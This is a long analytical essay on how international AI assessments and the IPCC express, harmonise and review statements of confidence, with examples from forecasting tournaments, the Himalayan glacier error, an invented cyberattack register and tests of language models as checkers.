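Bengio and colleagues added the institute's forecasts and the OECD's scenarios to their 2026 edition to give policymakers a more specific picture of what might happen. Later results overtook the FrontierMath forecast. It will also be easy to check the forecasts that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030 and that self-driving vehicles will still be in limited use that year.

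Bengio and colleagues also describe a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues deserve credit for printing both figures, because an average of 14% would have hidden the disagreement between the two groups. They then write that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but they don't state which group's estimates these were. Presumably they were the superforecasters', since 18% would be a decrease for the specialists.

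The forecasts would be more useful if the section also gave the spread within each group and the forecasters' record. Medians alone don't show how far the members of each group disagreed. The institute had published its results on the 2022 tournament in September 2025, so the section could have added one sentence: "In an earlier tournament, experts gave an average probability of 25% to the AI progress that then occurred, and superforecasters gave 10%." Readers could then see that 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 might well prove too low.

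### Long-range and one-off risks

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants in its tournament who were more accurate on short-run questions held different views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither those who worry about human extinction nor those who dismiss it can claim support from the better forecasters. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to separate skill from luck, or skill at predicting next year's test scores may be of little use for predicting the year 2100.

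Judgements about rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 5% chance this year and another gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.000001. Both are almost perfect, although the first expert thought the catastrophe was 50 times more likely. Several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which expert to believe, just as they are weak evidence that a safeguard works.

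When an event is too vague to score, researchers ask forecasters to predict someone's verdict on it instead. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but the forecasters' scores will partly reflect how well they predicted Bostrom's judgement. Such questions are also easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its account of one survey question because of an error over this kind of framing.

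A team can keep a record of its predictions about the steps that lead to a long-range risk, such as whether models will complete week-long tasks by 2028 or whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within a month. These predictions can be scored, unlike a 2026 estimate of catastrophe by 2100. If the team keeps underestimating how likely such steps are, its estimate of the final risk is probably too low as well, provided that estimate depends on them. Asking the same people again also helps. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members returned to a question they had first answered in the summer of 2025, so readers can see whether opinions changed as evidence arrived.

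### When experts remain split

Discussion and better questions won't remove every disagreement. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to differences between experts. An assessment that reports only the typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

Averaging the ends of the ranges can be even worse. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals but very unlikely in both experts' view. Combining the full distributions would spread the probability from 0 to 11. The IDEA protocol normally averages the ends because this is quick and easy to understand. Hemming and colleagues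 acknowledge in their guide that newer evidence counts against the practice, and they advise organisers to publish every expert's final estimate next to the combined one.

For a single yes-or-no event, an average can be a reasonable basis for a decision. If half the experts say 5% and half say 65%, a minister with no reason to prefer either half might plan for 35%. But "experts put the chance at 35%" would be false, since none of them does. Reporting only the average would also hide that one good study could move the estimate most of the way to 5% or 65%, which is a strong reason to pay for the study.

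The section on jobs in the *International AI Safety Report* is a good model in most respects. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists predict modest effects on the economy and little change in total employment, while others argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. They trace the dispute to assumptions about whether AI will eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people and whether it will create new kinds of work. They add that earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers, though many workers later saw strong gains in real wages, and that it is uncertain whether AI will generate new labour-intensive tasks on a large scale.

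A reader learns far more from this than from "the effect on employment is uncertain", because it shows what evidence to look for. If firms that adopt AI start creating many jobs that didn't exist before, the optimists' case becomes stronger.

The account still lacks numbers. Readers can't tell whether the camps are equal in size or whether one consists of a handful of people, and neither "modest" nor "significantly" has a figure or a date. The camps may not even disagree. One is predicting what will happen, while the other is predicting what would happen *if* AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. An economist could hold both views by thinking that AI won't get that far. To find out, the writers would have to put the same conditional question to both camps. They could then report the answers like this (with invented figures):

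> We asked 40 economists how the share of adults in work will change by 2035. Twenty-six expect a change of less than 2 percentage points, and 14 expect a fall of at least 5 points. They disagree mainly about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people by then. Thirty-three of the 40 would expect a fall of at least 5 points if it did.

The median answer would have been "little change", and a government would not have known that a third of the economists expected a large fall, or that most of the others would also expect one if AI became capable enough.

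Counting the experts also prevents a minority view from seeming as common as the majority view. If 38 economists expect one thing and two expect another, "economists disagree" is accurate but misleading. The count still depends on whom the writers invited. Economists who work on AI may have chosen the subject because they expect large effects, so the writers should state how they selected the 40 and how many declined to answer.

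## Harmonising the text

A summary can mislead readers even when the chapters behind it have good evidence and well-calibrated probabilities. Someone still has to put the findings side by side, shorten them and deal with contradictions. Harmonisation is the part of this work that makes chapters use the same terms, thresholds and assumptions. Each finding should still have the level of confidence that its own evidence supports. The IPCC's three working groups have shared one scale since 2010, and studies of how they used it show that much work remains after everyone agrees on the words.

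### What a common scale left undone

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* covers three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions. Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in the chapters and summaries, then interviewed 14 people who wrote or oversaw the two later reports.

The summaries for policymakers had come to use these terms more often. They averaged 4.3 per page in the 2007 assessment, compared with 11.0 in the land report and 10.8 in the ocean report. Most of the terms were levels of confidence, which made up 79% of the total in the first special report, 94% in the second and more than 98% in the third. Ratings of evidence and agreement, which help explain why confidence is high or low, never exceeded 1.5% of the total, although authors often used them in the chapters.

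Terms for low certainty also became rarer between the chapters and the summary. The interviewees thought a summary should concentrate on the most robust findings, and one said that governments could rightly ask why it mentioned anything the authors had low confidence in. People who read only the summary therefore get a more settled picture than the chapters give, even though this doesn't make any single sentence wrong.

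The chapters also differed from one another. In the report on 1.5°C, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's physical-science authors. That chapter may have had more numbers to work with, or its authors may have been in the habit of using such terms, and a word count can't show which. In the land report, authors wrote that large changes in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently without any probability in mind. Authors also often merged two findings from a chapter into one broader finding with a single label.

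The interviewees blamed a lack of time more than anything else. Most authors did the work on top of their normal jobs, in the evenings and at weekends, and some teams added the uncertainty terms only after they had written the rest of the text. The interviewees also wanted someone outside the chapter team to do more checking. They said the terms mattered less to them than meeting deadlines and covering the literature.

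More time would not have solved everything, because the authors understood the scale differently. Most treated a confidence level as a translation of the ratings for evidence and agreement. Two thought that assigning one also meant taking personal responsibility for the finding, which one of them called "upping the ante". One author considered "very confident" and "very likely" practically equivalent, while most of the others distinguished between them. The team that projected glacier melt lowered its confidence to medium because its models were simple, but one member admitted that they hadn't done this consistently.

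Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on the IPCC's physical-science volumes, so these explanations may fit the other disciplines better. But in 2017 Katharine Mach, who co-wrote the 2010 note, and her colleagues had already compared the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments and found the same growth in confidence terms and the same decline of low certainty in the summaries. They attributed some of the differences in usage to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences".

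Mach and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme that would abolish the confidence scale and replace the nine combinations of evidence and agreement with five levels of "scientific understanding". Teams could then no longer translate the same ratings into different levels of confidence. However, a few studies that all agree and many studies that conflict might both be given the same middle level, although the first case calls for more research and the second for an explanation of the conflict.

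The IPCC did not adopt the proposal for its sixth assessment, although it illustrated the 2010 scheme with a diagram from Mach and colleagues' article. An AI assessment could get most of the benefit of their proposal by printing only the confidence level and keeping the ratings for evidence and agreement in a separate record.

Consistent wording doesn't guarantee the right level of confidence either. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the qualifiers in the physical-science volume of the fifth assessment and found its tone "remarkably conservative". A count can't show whether that tone was too cautious or justified by the evidence. A team that always understates its confidence would pass every consistency check, so editors also need to see the reasons behind each level.

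### From first draft to summary

The procedure below has six steps. The steps marked "proposal" are a synthesis meant to address the faults in IPCC reports and in the two international reports on AI. Nobody has yet tested the procedure as a whole.

| Step | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the scale, and decide which subjects need one collective view and which need several | Before drafting | IPCC guidance |
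| 2. Agree shared assumptions and a rule for turning evidence and agreement into confidence | Before drafting | Proposal, extending a recommendation by Janzwood |
| 3. Enter every key finding in one register | First draft | Proposal |
| 4. Write a traceable account for each finding | First draft | IPCC guidance |
| 5. Compare findings on the same matter across chapters | Second draft | Proposal |
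| 6. Check each headline statement against its source sentence | Summary | Proposal, extending the practice of some IPCC authors |

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell teams to agree on a balanced way of reaching judgements before they face a specific case. This is good advice because once a dispute has begun, everyone can see which side a new rule would help.

The shared assumptions should fit on a page or two. They include definitions of terms such as "AI agent", the cutoff date for new evidence, the year from which authors measure change, and whether forecasts assume that current laws stay in place. If several chapters depend on how fast AI improves, they should use the same scenarios, and one team should estimate the probability of each scenario.

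Janzwood recommends that each chapter team write down its own rule for turning ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence, follow it consistently and print it in the chapter. When chapters build on one another, a single rule for all of them seems better. It might state that limited evidence with medium agreement normally means low confidence. A team could depart from the rule if it recorded why. IPCC authors also asked to practise on examples from their own chapters, which would show where people interpret the rule differently before those differences affect the text.

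The register is a table with one entry for every finding that might reach the summary. Each entry gives the exact claim, the ratings for evidence and agreement, the confidence, the likelihood if there is one, the conditions under which the claim holds, and any other entries it depends on. Minor claims need only a citation, because authors who are already working at weekends won't maintain a register of every sentence. This limit also makes clear which sentences need a label, which the IPCC's authors found hard to decide.

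A traceable account explains how the authors got from the evidence to the confidence they state. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest including the standards of evidence, how the team reconciled different lines of evidence, and the team's assumptions. In IPCC reports the account is in the body of the chapter, and each key finding in the chapter's executive summary refers to the section that contains it. A paragraph is often enough. A good account lets someone outside the team see why the confidence isn't one level higher or lower. If an earlier edition made the same claim, the account should also explain why the level has changed or stayed the same, since authors can become too attached to a previous judgement.

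In the fifth step, an editor sorts the register by subject instead of by chapter, so that all the entries on cyberattacks, for example, are together. The editor then checks whether the entries use the same definitions and periods, whether they rely on the same studies, and whether one entry relies on a claim that another puts in doubt. If two teams rate the same evidence differently, both must explain their ratings. The editor may change the wording, but only the chapter team may change the level of confidence, and it must record a reason.

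In the last step, someone who didn't write the headline statement compares it with its source sentence. The two should match in what the researchers measured, where and when, under what conditions the finding holds, and how sure the authors are. This check would have caught the United Nations panel's claim about tenfold faster discovery. One of Janzwood's interviewees described keeping a "line of sight" from merged findings to the evidence in the chapters. Listing the register entries behind each headline would make this routine, and two entries with different levels of confidence would need separate labels.

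### Three findings on cyberattacks

Suppose three chapter teams have written the following sentences (the sentences, the studies and all the figures are invented):

- **Technical chapter:** "AI agents can break into most small firms' networks (high confidence)."
- **Impact chapter:** "Serious break-ins at small firms will likely rise sharply by 2028."
- **Policy chapter:** "Making firms install security updates within 14 days would prevent most AI-enabled break-ins."

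The evidence is much weaker than the chapters suggest when read together. A minister who reads them all will think that the danger is proven, that the damage will grow, and that a cure is available.

The technical team relied on tests by two independent laboratories, each of which gave a leading AI agent 100 copies of small firms' networks with known, unrepaired flaws. The agent took control of 64 networks in one laboratory and 70 in the other, or 67% overall, with a 95% interval of 60–73%. Nobody was monitoring these networks, and in a small additional test with security staff on watch, the agent took control of only 6 out of 20. The finding deserves high confidence as a statement about unmonitored test networks with known flaws, but the original sentence left out all of those limits.

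The impact team had read that sentence and assumed that agents would succeed just as often against monitored networks. Its other evidence was a 20% rise in insurance claims, with no record of how many involved AI, and a survey of 15 specialists. The editor asks the team to replace "sharply" with a number and to state its assumption. The team settles on a rise of at least 50% between 2025 and 2028. It puts the probability of this at 70–80% if agents can take control of at least half of monitored test networks by the end of 2027, and at 20–30% if they can't.

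The technical team, which is responsible for that assumption, gives it a probability of 40–60%. The overall probability of the rise is therefore between 40% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) and 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), which is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. The team's "likely" was correct only if the assumption held.

The policy team had data from real firms. One country introduced a 14-day deadline for a single sector, and serious break-ins there fell from 40 to 28 per 1,000 firms over the next year. In similar sectors without a deadline, they fell from 40 to 36. The deadline therefore seems to have reduced break-ins by about 22% (95% interval 10–33%). The word "most" came from another laboratory test, in which the agent took control of only 8 out of 100 fully updated networks, 88% fewer than among networks with known flaws. But real firms miss update deadlines, and criminals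 can also get in with stolen passwords.

After these corrections, the register contains the following entries:

| | Technical finding (T4) | Impact finding (I2) | Policy finding (P7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agents took control of 67% (60–73%) of unmonitored test networks with known flaws | Serious break-ins at small firms rise by at least half from 2025 to 2028 | A 14-day deadline for updates reduces serious break-ins at small firms |
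| Evidence | Robust: two independent laboratories with similar results | Limited: insurance claims and 15 specialists | Medium: one comparison of sectors, one laboratory test |
| Agreement | High | Medium | High |
| Confidence | High | Low | Medium |
| Likelihood | None, because it is a measurement | 40–60% | None, because it is a causal finding |
| Conditions | Known flaws, nobody monitoring | No new deadline for updates | Enforcement as strict as in the sector studied |
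| Depends on | No other entry | Shared assumption A1, on monitored networks | No other entry, but one of T4's laboratories ran the test on updated networks |
| What would change the level | A failure to repeat the result | Claims data that identify AI attacks | A comparison from a period when agents are common |

The editor also noticed that the impact team's forecast assumed current laws, while the policy chapter discussed changing them. If the government introduces the deadline, the forecast no longer applies, so the entry now names that condition. The harmonised findings read:

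> In laboratory tests, AI agents took control of about two thirds of unmonitored networks with known flaws (high confidence). Without a new deadline for security updates, serious break-ins at small firms are about as likely as not (40–60%) to rise by at least half from 2025 to 2028 (low confidence, because the estimate comes mainly from specialists' judgement). If agents can take control of at least half of monitored test networks by the end of 2027, that rise is likely (70–80%). A 14-day deadline for security updates reduces serious break-ins at small firms (medium confidence). In one sector it cut them by about a fifth, before criminals commonly used AI agents.

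The three confidence levels still differ, as they should. The technical finding is a narrow measurement that a second laboratory has repeated. The impact finding is a forecast that depends on what AI will be able to do and how criminals will use it. The policy finding is firmer than the impact finding because break-ins are frequent enough for researchers to compare firms with and without the deadline. But the comparison comes from one country and predates the attacks that worry the minister. Labelling all three "medium confidence" would understate confidence in the technical finding and overstate it in the impact finding.

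None of these changes required a new study. The technical chapter already contained the evidence for a more cautious forecast, but the impact team hadn't seen it because the sentence the team relied on didn't mention monitoring.

### Language models as checkers

Comparing register entries is tedious, and teams will be tempted to give it to a language model. In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested a related skill in three commercial models of that year. They collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each ending with a level of confidence. They removed the labels from a test set of 300 and asked the models to choose among low, medium, high and very high.

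GPT-4 chose the right confidence level for 44% of the sentences, and for 47% when given four examples first. Three people without expertise in the subject got 36% right, and choosing at random would give about 25%. When the IPCC had low confidence in a statement, the models' average rating was above medium, which is a dangerous error for a checker to make.

The models distinguished confidence levels better in the volume that the IPCC published before GPT-3.5's training data ended. Their ratings followed the true levels only about half as closely for the two later volumes. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised the earlier volume, but note that the volumes also cover different subjects. A model can't have memorised an assessment that is still in draft, so the weaker results better indicate how these models would have performed as checkers.

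The task was also partly guesswork, because a sentence rarely contains the evidence behind it. No climate experts took the test, so it is unclear how high a score was possible.

These models are now more than three years old. In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested newer ones on simulated forecasts and did give them the data. For each of 100 forecasts, a model was given 100 numbers and chose one term for the likelihood and another for the uncertainty. The researchers did this for six subjects and ten randomness settings, with ten repetitions each.

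| Measure (1 is best) | GPT-5.4 | The other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Same likelihood term for the same forecast | 1.0 | Above 0.8 for five of the eight |
| Likelihood terms in the right order | 0.96 | 0.78 or lower |
| Uncertainty terms in the right order | 0.37 | Below 0.40 |

GPT-5.4's likelihood terms were also close to reference values from the IPCC and an earlier study, with an average error of about 8 percentage points. But like the other models, it described uncertainty with a few moderate terms, such as "somewhat certain", almost regardless of the data. When the researchers measured uncertainty in another way, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, which is still poor. Giving the models the exact statistics instead of raw numbers didn't help, so they apparently had difficulty choosing the words. The scoring may be slightly harsh, because models lost points for never using some terms,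 and avoiding extreme words can be reasonable.

A language model therefore shouldn't set or approve levels of confidence in an assessment. GPT-5.4 could probably check whether "likely" fits a printed range of 70–80%, but a few lines of ordinary code can do that without error. A language model's most promising use, which neither study tested, is comparing a headline statement with its source sentence and pointing out a missing condition or a changed measure.

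A team can test the model before relying on it. It could take 40 headlines that match their sources, introduce an error into 20 of them, and count how many errors the model finds and how many correct headlines it flags by mistake. If the model found 16 of the 20 errors, it would be useful as a second reader, but a person would still have to read every headline because the model would miss a fifth of the errors.

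All chapter teams should follow the same rule on using these tools. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, describe scenarios in which chapters use AI in different ways and readers notice. They also warn that AI systems that pass on the findings could dilute the IPCC's carefully chosen language about uncertainty. But they think detailed logs of AI agents' actions might make an assessment easier to trace. Such logs would help an editor trace a sentence to its source, but they can't replace a traceable account because they don't contain the authors' reasons for choosing a level of confidence.

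### Disagreement and readable prose

An economist who expects most jobs to survive may see harmonisation as a way of making her agree with the computer scientists. Her suspicion is reasonable, because Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it and then become overconfident in it. An editor who asks two teams to explain why they differ puts pressure on both to agree, and the easiest way to do that is for both to write "medium confidence".

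Shared terms can also reveal a disagreement that the original text hid. Suppose the impact team in the cyberattack example thinks the technical team is too optimistic about AI agents, and puts the probability of the shared assumption at 20–30% instead of 40–60%. The overall probability that break-ins rise by at least half is then 30–45%. In the first draft, both teams might have accepted "will likely rise sharply". After harmonisation, the summary can include both ranges and the reason for the difference, which is that the teams disagree about whether agents will get past security staff. A government can then ask for a test of whether agents can do this.

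Allowing only chapter teams to change confidence levels gives some protection against pressure from editors. Recording every change and the reason for it also helps. If most levels moved towards the middle during editing and few of the recorded reasons refer to evidence, the editors have probably reduced real differences and should restore the earlier levels. Teams that still disagree after seeing each other's evidence should say so in the summary.

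The complaint about readability is harder to answer. The three original sentences on cyberattacks had 35 words, and the harmonised version is more than three times as long. Labels can also be uninformative. Future Earth objected that "(high confidence)" after a general statement in an IPCC summary seems to add little more than "we think that". One of Janzwood's interviewees was strongly encouraged to end every section with a sentence containing uncertainty language, a practice that can easily produce unnecessary labels.

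Much of the extra length in the example comes from the conditions and figures, which readers need to understand the claims. The labels add only a few words. Editors can keep the prose readable by labelling only the findings in the register, giving a reason in the text when confidence is low, and leaving the ratings of evidence and agreement in an annex. If a summary is still too long, cutting a whole finding is better than cutting the conditions from all of them. Editors should choose which finding to cut by its importance to the reader, not its level of confidence.

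## Who reviews the statements of confidence

Editors who compare a summary with its chapters can find a changed word or a missing condition, but they usually work for the people who wrote the document. An outside reviewer is more likely to object that the evidence never justified "high confidence". The IPCC has decades of experience with outside review, including one famous failure. There is much less experience with outside review of the two international reports on AI, and one of them describes no outside review before publication.

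### How the IPCC reviews a report

IPCC authors send their first full draft to experts. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register and comment, usually for about eight weeks. The authors then revise the chapters, add a draft of the summary for policymakers, and send both to governments and experts for a second round. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers after the report is finished.

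Each chapter also has at least two review editors, scientists who advise the authors but don't write the chapter. They check that the authors have taken the comments seriously and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

Governments comment once more on the final draft of the summary, and then their delegates meet to approve it sentence by sentence, with the authors present to defend the science. This is the strictest stage of review, and it covers only the summary, the shortest part of the report. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole.

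The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science received 78,007 review comments, or about 333 for each of its 234 authors. A reviewer who thinks that "high confidence" should be "medium" has to get attention amid hundreds of requests to cite another study or correct a figure, and no stage of the review is reserved for statements of confidence.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The chapter on Asia in the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. This was badly wrong. The glaciers were thinning by less than a metre a year on average, and at that rate ice 100 metres thick would last more than a century.

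Future Earth describes the mistake as writing 2035 instead of 2350. But 2350 came from a 1996 estimate for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, not a forecast for the Himalayas. The IPCC had cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the year 2035 from a magazine article that quoted one scientist.

A reader could have noticed a problem without knowing anything about ice. According to the next sentence, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, the same year by which they were supposed to have disappeared. The Himalayan glaciers actually cover only a few tens of thousands of square kilometres.

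The review process offered several chances to catch the error. Reviewers commented on the passage, but the InterAcademy Council later found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments. The review editors could have insisted on proper answers. Government delegates never discussed the sentence because it wasn't in the summary. The IPCC acknowledged the error only in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

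The wrong date was a copying error that anyone could make. The error in stating confidence was the phrase "very high", which implied strong evidence when the only evidence was a single remark at third hand. If the writers had been required to record their reason for choosing those words, they would have had to look for an original study that did not exist.

### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

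The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for a review in March 2010, and the council published it in August. The council judged the IPCC's process successful overall but wanted review editors to use their authority more. It proposed that they summarize the most significant objections soon after the comments arrive. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other comments on substance, and ignore the purely editorial ones. An objection to a rating of "very high" confidence would then be less likely to be overlooked among minor corrections.

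The council devoted a whole chapter to evidence and uncertainty. Besides a common rating of evidence and agreement, it recommended that authors:

- give a traceable account of how they reached each rating;
- state a probability only for a well-defined outcome with sufficient evidence, and explain whether it comes from measurements, models or judgement;
- stop using the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes;
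- print numbers as well as words for likelihood;
- use formal elicitation for key results where practical.

The IPCC's guidance note of 2010 took up much of this advice.

One of the council's examples was the claim that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed farming could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The authors had given it high confidence on little evidence. Unlike the sentence on glaciers, this one was in the summary, so delegates from all over the world had approved it, but approval by governments is a poor substitute for checking the evidence. The words "some", "could" and "up to" left little for a delegate to object to or for a later measurement to refute.

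Future Earth reports that part of the response to the errors was stricter language about uncertainty in the next volume on impacts. Stricter language would have helped with the African yields, but it would not have been enough for the glaciers, because authors who rely on a magazine article can still choose a term from an official scale.

### Do governments change the stated confidence?

Delegates sometimes change the stated level of confidence. According to news reports of the approval meeting in Brussels in April 2007, the draft expressed "very high confidence" that warming was already affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia objected, and the compromise was to leave out the level of confidence, so the published sentence states the effect as a fact. Under the 2010 rules, an unqualified statement is the strongest kind of claim, so a later reader could mistake the omission for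 an increase in confidence.

The 2021 approval session, held online over 12 days, is better documented. *Uncertainty* quotes a record of the negotiations in which Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the finding that humans have warmed the climate. India argued that the confidence differed between parts of the climate system. The co-chair of the working group called the sentence a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. They kept "unequivocally" but changed "the climate system" to the atmosphere, ocean and land. The authors kept their level of confidence by accepting a more specific claim, which is a reasonable outcome for any review.

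In another exchange, Saudi Arabia wanted to call greenhouse gases the "main" cause of a warming trend, not the "dominant" one. Its delegate argued that "dominant" wasn't calibrated language and that "more than 50%" meant "likely", not "very likely". The second argument was mistaken, because "more than 50%" was the share of the warming that the gases had caused, while "very likely" was the probability that their share was that large. Someone can be 95% sure that more than half of an audience is over 40. The published sentence uses "main", as Saudi Arabia preferred, but also "very likely".

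Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that they did not regard it as a fact because natural variability could be high in the near term or at low levels of warming.

These exchanges suggest that authors can defend a level of confidence if they have a reason ready, but they don't show that governments have no influence. *Uncertainty* suggests that authors use more confidence terms partly because they expect delegates to ask for them. That expectation may also help explain why so few findings with low confidence reach the summaries. If an author drops a tentative finding before the meeting, the record of the negotiations won't show it. Researchers could measure the direct effect of governments by comparing each finding's confidence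 level in the last draft before approval with its level in the published summary, but the indirect effect would be much harder to measure.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues gave governments a smaller role. Specialists from outside the writing team commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel of government and international nominees, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Together, the writers had full discretion over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility.

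No country can hold up publication until the writers replace "likely" with "possible", which protects statements of confidence from pressure. But a reviewer with a good objection can't insist on an answer either. IPCC authors have to explain publicly why they rejected a comment, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe no similar requirement, so a reader can't tell whether an expert questioned a particular "likely" or what the writers replied.

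The pool of reviewers included about 70 named informal reviewers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. Among the companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the writers were assessing. Developers can correct technical mistakes that nobody else would notice, but they also have an interest in how dangerous their products appear. Publishing their comments would let readers judge for themselves. At least five of the civil society organisations also employed someone on the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and those organisations' comments weren't necessarily lenient, but the review was somewhat less external than readers might assume from the long list of reviewers.

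A more basic problem was that the writers had given the reviewers no scale for words like "likely". A reviewer could object that "likely" was too strong, but could not argue that the evidence supported a probability of only 50% when the word was defined as at least 66%. The summary's overly broad claim that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software also remained after all these stages.

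The rules for the first report allowed for dissent. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final say on wording, but advisory panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The writers also had to say where experts agreed and explain where and why they didn't. The rules applied to both versions of the first report, and the UK government called for a review of them before any further report.

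### The United Nations panel

Maria Ressa, co-chair of the United Nations panel, told reporters at a briefing on 1 July 2026 that the members had written the preliminary report "in about a month and a half". They had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel's account of this process mentions no outside review. The panel calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that the consultation was to come afterwards.

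Two slips suggest haste. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous", and their reference list includes the same OECD volume three times. Neither slip affects a finding, but the claim of a tenfold speed-up in materials discovery went through the same process, and an outside chemist who followed the reference would probably have caught the error.

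Ressa described a different safeguard, which was that forty scientists from different backgrounds had to agree. She said this moved them towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". This is hard to reconcile with the report's disclaimer, under which no member has to endorse every point.

Negotiation is also a much better test of whether members agree on a statement than of whether the evidence supports it. Forty people can easily agree on a sentence about self-driving laboratories that none of them has checked, particularly if only a few of them are chemists. A government also needs more than the minimum that all members accept. If some members put a risk at 5% and others at 40%, they can all sign "at least 5%", but a minister also needs to know that some of them put it at 40%.

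The next table compares the three processes.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts before publication | Two rounds, open to anyone with declared expertise | Invited specialists, companies and civil society | None described |
| Authors' duty to reviewers | Answer every comment in writing | Consider comments and use them where appropriate | None described |
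| Role of governments | Comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Nominees comment on a draft | No approval |
| Dissent | Recorded on request | Footnote or appendix under the 2024 rules for the first report | General disclaimer |

The panel's rules may still change. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that the resolution that created the panel did not specify how it should set its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides these. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out without such guidance. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks this is a lot to ask of experts who mostly don't know the United Nations. The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, but that is much weaker than a duty to have drafts reviewed.

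The panel has little time for review. The civil society project CADE expects the panel's first full report to inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first Dialogue. Two eight-week comment periods, as in the IPCC, would take less than four of those months. The panel could fit them in if it had a complete draft by the end of 2026 and kept the report short.

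### Does the panel have to prove its independence?

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to trust its members because they are scientists. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture, but argue that the panel hasn't given readers the means to rule it out.

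The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but Tucker and colleagues find only a "smoothed broad consensus" in the report. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and use calibrated language so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each position. They also complain that the panel warns about developers assessing their own models and then relies on developers' evidence without explaining how it corrects for this.

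The last complaint is partly fair. One of their examples is the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. That estimate comes from METR, which doesn't build the models it tests, so their term "developer-adjacent" is a stretch. But METR does depend on developers for some of its access, and if the estimate had come with a confidence rating and a reason for it, readers would have known how much the panel trusted it.

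According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work. Bengio, the other co-chair, defended this separation at the July briefing. He said that facts get distorted when they mix with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to leave policy to the Global Dialogue, where governments negotiate. Tucker and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether states filter the panel's reports. The FAQ partly answers this, although governments still appoint the members and three governments help to pay for the work.

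The United Nations replies that members must disclose any personal interest that could create a conflict, but that doesn't make the disclosures public. Oweke notes that four of the forty members have their main job at large American technology companies. A reader may want to know whether any of the four worked on the findings about the concentration of AI development. Tucker and colleagues cite the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of individual members' forms, and the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews the forms in confidence. They set a decent example by disclosing that Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network.

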